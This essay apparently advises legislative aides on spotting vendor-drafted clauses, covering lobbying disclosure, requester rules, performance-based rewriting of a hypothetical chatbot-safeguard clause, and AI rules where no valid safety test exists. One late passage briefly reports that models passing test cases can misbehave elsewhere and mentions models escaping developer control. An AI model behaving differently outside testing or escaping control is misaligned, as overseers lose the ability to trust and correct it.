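The aide should still ask who chose the 95% threshold. If the laboratory tested the products on 1,000 harmful replies and A caught 953 while B caught 946, the gap could easily be chance. The threshold would then separate two products that may be equally good, and A might have suggested it for that reason. If B caught only 600, A's lead would be real, and legislators could reasonably keep the threshold even though A would face no price competition for a while.

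A long list of suppliers can also be misleading. Suppose four companies sell rule engines that meet the original clause, but all four license the same patent from A. The price of every engine a chatbot developer could buy would include A's royalty, and A could raise it or refuse to renew the licences once the bill passed. The aide should therefore count the patent owners as well as the products, which requires asking each seller whose patents it pays to use and when the licence ends. Some sellers may have agreed to keep the terms secret, but they can probably say whether they depend on a competitor's permission.

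In other cases the sponsor wrote the text but got the method from a company's demonstration. ZeroEyes' presentation in Kansas included real surveillance photos of guns at places such as schools and parking lots, according to Fortune (2024). A legislator who watched A's engine block a disturbing message might then write the chatbot clause in her own words. A phrase search would find no copied text, and she could truthfully say that no company had drafted the clause.

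Counting suppliers and asking about harm would still expose the problem, because neither requires knowing who wrote the clause. An aide with only two hours should start there. Committee agendas and videos may also show who gave a demonstration before the sponsor wrote the bill.

### What lobbying registers leave out

How much an aide can learn from a lobbying register depends on the state. In *HB 1360* (2026), F Minus, a research group that tracks fossil fuel lobbyists, counted 18 states that require lobbyists to list the bills they work on by number, but only eight that require them to disclose their positions. Iowa's lobbyists must declare a position before they start lobbying on a bill, and Colorado's must report a new position within 72 hours. In Maryland, reports on the January-to-April session aren't due until May 31.

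Budget bills are especially hard to check. New York requires lobbyists to report only a bill number, even for budget bills hundreds of pages long, according to Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). Idaho's lobbyists must report which sections of a spending bill they are trying to influence. Kansas lobbyists report their spending but don't have to list individual bills. A rule like Idaho's could have drawn attention to the gun-detection paragraph in Kansas's 2024 school budget.

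Even a detailed lobbying register rarely includes draft text. Wisconsin asks lobbyists to upload supporting documents such as memos, according to Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026). But the state's entry for the mapping bill in Eye on Lobbying's *Legislative Efforts* contains no wording from either company.

Lobbyists also leave details out of their disclosures. F Minus found that fossil fuel lobbyists in Maryland complied with the rule on bill numbers only 55% of the time in the first half of 2025. One submitted testimony for the American Petroleum Institute against a bill limiting fossil fuels in new buildings, but his disclosure form described the work as "general representation". The state's guidance asks for bill numbers only "where possible", which gives lobbyists an excuse to omit them. Other errors are innocent, such as a Wisconsin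 landlords' group that Eye on Lobbying lists under the companion mapping bill with the note "Wrong registration".

A company that sends a model bill privately, as Workday did, may leave no public copy to search for. A company can also work through a trade group. If A belonged to an association of chatbot safety companies, the register might list only the association as a supporter of the clause. The aide would then have to ask which member proposed the text and whether the other members could comply with it.

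### Legislatures that disclose who asked for a bill

Some legislatures publish more than their lobbying registers do. Oregon comes closest to requiring disclosure of who drafted a bill. Oregon Statutes' *Or. Rev. Stat. § 171.127* (2026) requires each bill to name any outside person or organisation that formally requested it, which it defines as giving a legislator or committee "a drafted measure". The chief sponsor must also sign a statement that the list of requesters is complete.

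That law would require A's name on the chatbot bill if A had handed the sponsor a finished draft, but probably not if A had only demonstrated its engine. The law applies when a legislator submits a bill for filing, so it doesn't seem to cover wording that a company supplies later for an amendment. It also depends on the sponsor's honesty, because the clerk's office accepts the names it receives and generally doesn't research them, according to the Oregon Legislature's *“At the request of…” Criteria*.

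Rule 701 in the Kansas House of Representatives' *House Resolution No. 6004* (2025) requires each House bill to name whoever requested it. Members adopted the requirement in 2021, but the legislature's technology staff did not put it into practice until January 2024, according to Hanna's *In the Kansas House, when lobbyists ask for new laws*. The requirement is useful in Kansas because committees sponsor almost 85% of bills there, which can hide who wanted them. For example, one bill on electricity rates now shows that a lobbyist for the utility Evergy requested it.

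The Kansas House rule covers who requested a bill rather than who wrote it. The Kansas Legislature's *HB 2381* (2025), a gun-detection bill from February 2025, had five conditions that closely matched ALEC's model policy, but its first page has only the line "Requested by Representative Tarwater". That may accurately identify who asked the committee for the bill, but it doesn't show where the text came from. The last action listed for the bill is a move to another committee two weeks later. The programme became law through a Senate budget bill, which the House rule doesn't cover.

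Some legislators think such labels distract from a bill's content. In 2017 the Kansas House rejected a proposal to put the introducing legislator's name on every bill. Representative Blaine Finch argued that a bill's merit lies in its idea, "not necessarily the person who brings it", according to Kansas Public Radio's *Kansas House Rejects Proposal Barring Anonymous Bills* (2017). David Adkins, a former Kansas legislator who heads the Council of State Governments, told Hanna that members might use the name of a lobbyist or group to decide how to vote without reading the text. Both objections are reasonable if legislators judge a bill by the name alone, but an aide would mainly use the name to find out whom to call.

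Hawaii's House publishes a list of who asked for the bills that members introduce "by request". This is an improvement on the 2021–2022 session, when more than 100 such House bills did not identify the requester, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaii Lawmakers Should Identify The People Asking For Legislation* (2022). But members supply the names themselves, and a name may not reveal who wanted the bill. The House's *2026 House Bills Introduced By Request* (2026) lists the Chamber of Commerce of Hawaii as the requester of two bills but doesn't show whether a particular member company proposed them. *2025 House Bills Introduced By Request* (2025) lists a consultant for one bill but doesn't show whether she had a client.

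California's bill analyses often name an outside sponsor, but a Sacramento Bee review found no rule requiring it, according to Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* (2013). Dan Schnur, who directed a politics institute at the University of Southern California, said legislators would publicize support from nurses or firefighters but probably not from tobacco companies.

Wisconsin's drafting files can show how a bill's text developed. The state's Legislative Reference Bureau keeps these files and posts them online, as time permits, after a legislator introduces the bill, according to the bureau's *Drafting Files*. In 2014 the Wisconsin State Journal used such files to show that a wealthy donor had helped a legislator write a bill that would have lowered the donor's child support payments, according to PR Watch (2015).

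The files vary widely, and the Wisconsin Legislative Reference Bureau warns that they may not reveal what a legislator intended. They also contain only what people put in writing. Unnamed sources told the Center for Media and Democracy that a former head of the bureau had encouraged staff to phone legislators instead of emailing them, to avoid leaving a record (*Mergers of Legislative Council and Legislative Reference Bureau Discussed Behind Closed Doors*).

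## Drafting a law that stays open to better methods

If the sponsor of the hypothetical chatbot bill deleted the patent and ten-state conditions, two of product A's competitors would qualify. The clause would still require a rule engine, so a chatbot company couldn't use products D or E, in which an AI model judges each reply, even if they blocked more of the harmful messages. To allow those products, the sponsor would have to rewrite the clause to specify the harm to prevent instead of the method.

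### The chatbot clause, rewritten

The original might read: "An operator shall pass every reply of a companion chatbot through a deterministic dialogue safeguard that holds a United States patent and is in use in at least ten states." Four lines could replace it, with percentages that are also invented:

| Purpose | New wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An operator must keep its companion chatbot from sending minors sexual messages or encouragement to hurt themselves. | The original named a technique but no harm. |
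| Result | The operator's safeguard must block at least 95% of harmful test replies and at most 2% of harmless ones. | Test results replace the patent and the ten states as evidence of quality. |
| Test | A laboratory with no financial tie to any operator or supplier must run the test every six months, on replies it has not published. | The original had no test. |
| Method | An operator may use any safeguard that passes. | Products B to E can compete. |

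The limit on blocking harmless replies is necessary because a filter that blocked every reply would catch 100% of the harmful ones. The limit also penalises an engine that blocks harmless stories such as *Sleeping Beauty*.

No test can measure the 95% exactly. If the laboratory uses 2,000 harmful replies, a safeguard that really blocks 95% of such replies will score below 95% about half the time. The bill could therefore set the pass mark at 94%. A safeguard that really blocks 95% would then fail about one test in fifty, and one that really blocks 93% would pass about one in twenty-five.

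Keeping the replies secret stops companies from training their products on them, but it also makes a wrong result hard to challenge. The laboratory could show a company the replies its product got wrong and then remove those replies from the test. People must also decide which replies count as harmful, and they may disagree about one that tells a grieving fourteen-year-old that many people think about dying. Leaving out disputed replies would make the scores more reliable but would also exclude some of the cases that matter most.

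### Rules that already favour results over methods

Some existing rules favour clauses like the new one, though most don't bind a state legislature. Federal agencies should prefer performance standards "where feasible and appropriate", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119*. Where a standard mixes results and methods, agencies should choose the version that leaves the most flexibility. The circular covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to Congress or the Kansas legislature.

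The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires member countries, wherever appropriate, to base product rules on "performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". The US government must take "reasonable measures" to make the states comply, so the agreement affects a state legislature only indirectly. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a company that a state law shuts out can't bring one itself. The agreement doesn't cover services, which may include online chatbots, or goods that governments buy for their own use, which probably include gun detectors for public schools.

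Purchasing rules deal more directly with single-supplier criteria. Under a *brand name or equal* description, an official may name a product but must accept any other that matches its important characteristics. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions* requires the official to list these "salient physical, functional, or performance characteristics."

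An official could defeat the purpose of allowing equal products by listing every feature of the named one. Another federal purchasing rule, also titled *Use of brand name or equal purchase descriptions*, therefore directs officials to avoid characteristics that "do not materially affect the intended end use" and needlessly restrict competition. The thirty-state condition in Kansas would probably have failed that test, because having customers in other states doesn't help software detect a gun in Kansas.

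Sometimes only one company makes what the government needs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Items peculiar to one manufacturer*, as it stood in October 2024, let an official require one company's feature if it was essential and market research showed that other products couldn't meet the need, even if modified. Kristey Williams told Kansas senators that she saw no alternative to ZeroEyes' software, a claim that a federal official would have had to support with market research.

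Organisations that spend federal grants face a similar limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, they may not specify a brand without allowing "an equal" product, although the Office of Management and Budget (2026) proposed rewriting the grant rules in May. Some states have their own version, such as California, where *Public Contract Code section 3400* bans specifications for public building work that limit bidding "directly or indirectly, to any one specific concern".

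These rules bind the people who spend the money, but a legislature can usually override its own purchasing law by passing a later one, and conditions in a budget bill may do that. Missouri already had laws requiring competitive bidding when its legislature passed the gun-detection grants, and the governor had to veto the grants to stop them.

### Constitutional limits on laws for one company

Some state constitutions limit the legislature's power to pass a *special law* for one person, place or company. Louisiana's constitution, for example, forbids special laws that give a private corporation "any special or exclusive right, privilege, or immunity".

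A single-supplier criterion can often survive such a limit, because courts tend to ask whether anyone else could join the favoured group later. They are more likely to uphold the law if someone could, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Special Legislation*. The ten-state condition in the chatbot clause would probably pass, since any company might reach ten states one day. If the bill instead required use in ten states on January 1, 2026, no other company could ever qualify, and a court would be more likely to strike it down. Better Balance's *State Substantive and Procedural Constraints* (2017) describes a case in which Missouri's supreme court upheld laws that in effect singled out one city, because their criteria, such as population, could change.

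Kansas used to have a stricter rule. In 1934 its supreme court considered a law that applied to school districts in counties with 13,200 to 13,450 people, an area of 650 to 750 square miles and property values within a narrow range. The court called the law a "travesty", according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Opinion No. 80-199* (1980).

Voters removed the ban on special laws in November 1974, as the Kansas Attorney General's *Opinion No. 75-93* (1975) explains. The Kansas Constitution's *Uniform operation of laws of a general nature* still requires general laws to apply uniformly across the state. The 1980 opinion concluded that a statute could now name a county. That opinion was about local governments, and no court had yet interpreted the new wording, but it suggests that legislators could have left ZeroEyes' name in the 2024 bill without violating this part of the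 constitution.

Courts might not enforce a ban even where one exists. In 1991 the Colorado Supreme Court upheld economic incentives that a dissent called "peculiarly tailored to grant a special privilege to United Airlines" (*In re Interrogatory Propounded by Governor Roy Romer*). The legal scholar Justin Long calls the courts' approach to these bans "dead-letter treatment".

Ferguson (2025), in *Contesting State Capture*, is more hopeful. He argues that state courts often do enforce constitutional limits on legislatures, and that advocates should ask them for stricter review of laws that serve private interests. The prospect of a lawsuit might also discourage companies from seeking such laws. Lawsuits would be a useful fallback, but a competitor would still have to pay for a case it might well lose, so it is safer to fix the clause before the vote.

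### Keeping the clause up to date

Before they vote, legislators can ask every company that supplies text or testifies for a bill to list its relevant patents and pending applications, and to promise to license them on FRAND terms. The promise should cover every patent that compliance requires, unlike SawStop's pledge of a single patent. It should also bind anyone who later buys the patents, as federal policy on private standards recommends.

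But a patent owner that legislators have never heard of won't have promised anything. The redrafted chatbot clause reduces this problem, because a company that can't get a licence can use another method, unless every method that passes needs the same patent.

A statute can also leave technical details to an agency, which can usually change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. The model chatbot bill by Winters and colleagues does this by requiring the attorney general, or another official the state chooses, to write rules that describe the risks to users, the measurements companies must use, and the information they must publish. The redrafted clause could state the harm, require an independent test, and leave the pass marks to the attorney general.

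When a law delegates rulemaking to an agency, vendors can lobby the agency instead of the legislature. California's air regulator was using delegated power when it relied on Unocal's research without knowing about the company's patent application. An agency may also lack the staff to write good rules, or any rules. The monthly risk assessments in the model chatbot bill, for example, would mean little until the attorney general chose the measurements.

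Regular reviews can catch rules that have gone out of date. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to review each private standard in their regulations every three to five years, or sooner if someone shows an urgent safety reason or a change in technology. For AI, the early reviews matter more than the scheduled ones, because a law passed in July 2025 that required developers to monitor their models' written reasoning would have needed review within seventeen months. A bill could let anyone with test results for a better method request a review at any time, and give the agency ninety days to reply. But a review only produces advice unless the agency has the power to change the rule.

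With a *sunset clause*, a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Perault and Brennen include one in each of the model state bills they published on the website Lawfare. The bills expire after four years, and the legislature can extend them only for a limited period. In *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, Perault and Brennen argue that legislators often act as if they know how a technology law will turn out, and should run more experiments.

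An expiry date makes people who want to keep a rule argue for it, but it doesn't make legislators look at the evidence. A vendor that earns millions from a mandate will send lobbyists to the renewal hearing, while parents whose children benefit from a good rule may not know it is about to lapse. Renewal should therefore depend on a published evaluation, which the state has to pay for from the start.

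### Pilots that can show whether a method works

One of the Lawfare bills would set up a trial programme to certify tools that check or estimate users' ages. Any company could pay $1,000 to apply, whether it sells such a tool or built one for its own website. A working group of eleven people from government, universities, industry and non-profit organisations would judge each tool on accuracy, privacy, security and fairness. The group would normally have to decide within 60 days and explain any refusal, and a refused company could reapply 30 days later.

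This is much more open than a law that names one way to check ages, but the working group could still favour a supplier. It could refuse an application "for any reason". It would also have to consider whether one of the applicant's competitors had already taken part, and the bill doesn't specify whether that should help or hurt the applicant.

Companies in the trial would report complaints, accuracy and effects on children. But the bill doesn't require a comparison group. If children on certified websites suffered less harm, nobody could tell whether the age checks were the reason or whether the most careful companies had been the first to apply.

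The chatbot bill could begin with a pilot in which the state randomly chooses 100,000 teenagers' accounts to get a safeguard immediately and another 100,000 to get it six months later. If 1% of the accounts without the safeguard received a harmful reply in the first month, that would be about 1,000 accounts. If the safeguard halved that rate, about 500 accounts with it would receive one, a difference far too large to be chance. Chatbot harms are common enough to study this way, but school shootings are too rare.

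Half the teenagers in the trial wait six months for the safeguard. That is a drawback if the safeguard works, but nobody knows yet whether it does, and a staggered start may be unavoidable anyway if companies need time to install it. Parents should know about the trial, and the state should end it early if the results are clear.

Another of the Lawfare bills covers generative AI, such as chatbots. While a company took part in a trial, the state would not enforce some of its privacy, consumer protection, antitrust and defamation laws against the product being tested. This could let companies test tools they would otherwise avoid for legal reasons. The exemption also gives a company with a weak product a reason to join, so the state should waive only the rules that would make the trial impossible.

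### When no valid test exists

The redrafted clause works because a laboratory can collect chatbot replies and count the harmful ones. Nobody can do the same for an AI model that might escape its developer's control or help someone start an epidemic. Such disasters are too rare to count, and a model that does well on a set of test cases can still misbehave elsewhere, as Anthropic's experiments with fictional dilemmas showed. A performance standard with a bad test could be worse than none, since a dangerous model would officially pass.

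This objection is correct, and the federal preference for performance standards allows for it with the words "where feasible and appropriate". But if nobody can measure whether a model is safe, nobody can measure how much safer a vendor's method makes it either. The lack of a test is therefore a poor argument for requiring that method permanently. Legislators have three main alternatives:

| Option | What it achieves without a safety test | Main weakness |
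|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Collects evidence that could lead to a test | Doesn't stop a dangerous release |
| Liability | Gives companies a reason to find the best method themselves | Works poorly if the harm is larger than the company can pay for |
| Temporary design rule | Puts a specific precaution in place now | The precaution may do little, and legislators may renew it out of habit |

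Reporting duties, such as those in California's SB 53, are the easiest to justify because they place little burden on developers and let them use any safety method. But a developer that searches hard for problems will have more to report than one that doesn't. If the public or the press treats a long list of incidents as a sign of carelessness, companies will learn to search for problems less.

Liability doesn't require legislators to choose a safety method. The model chatbot bill by Winters and colleagues would hold even careful providers liable, which would give them a reason to adopt a better safeguard as soon as one appeared. This approach suits harms that happen often and that a court can trace to a product.

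Liability works less well for disasters, because a developer can't pay more than it has. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $100 million to the public. But a developer with only $1 billion to lose would save an average of just $10 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, if any insurer would sell enough cover.

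A design rule works better when waiting is dangerous, the precaution is cheap and likely to help, an inspector can easily check it, and no single company controls the supply. For example, a law could require two employees to give approval before anyone copies a powerful model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Nobody can calculate how much this lowers the risk of a catastrophe, but it makes theft by one dishonest employee harder, and an auditor can check the access records. Any developer could set it up without buying a particular product.

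Design rules also make sense when the public has to recognise the result. Winters and colleagues leave the measurement of risk to an official, but their bill specifies when a chatbot must tell people that they are not talking to a human: before the first reply, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. An inspector can easily check the timing of these notices, whereas a rule that users must "understand" what they are talking to would be much harder to enforce.

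A temporary rule on model weights could read: "Until March 1, 2029, a developer must have two authorised employees approve each copy of a covered model's weights, or use another control that the agency finds at least as protective." The second half is an equivalency clause. Without an agreed test for what is equally protective, the agency would have to rely on expert judgement, so it should publish its reasons and let developers appeal.

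The expiry date should fall while the legislature is sitting, with enough time left for a hearing. If a Texas rule expired in June of an even-numbered year, legislators would normally not return for more than six months.
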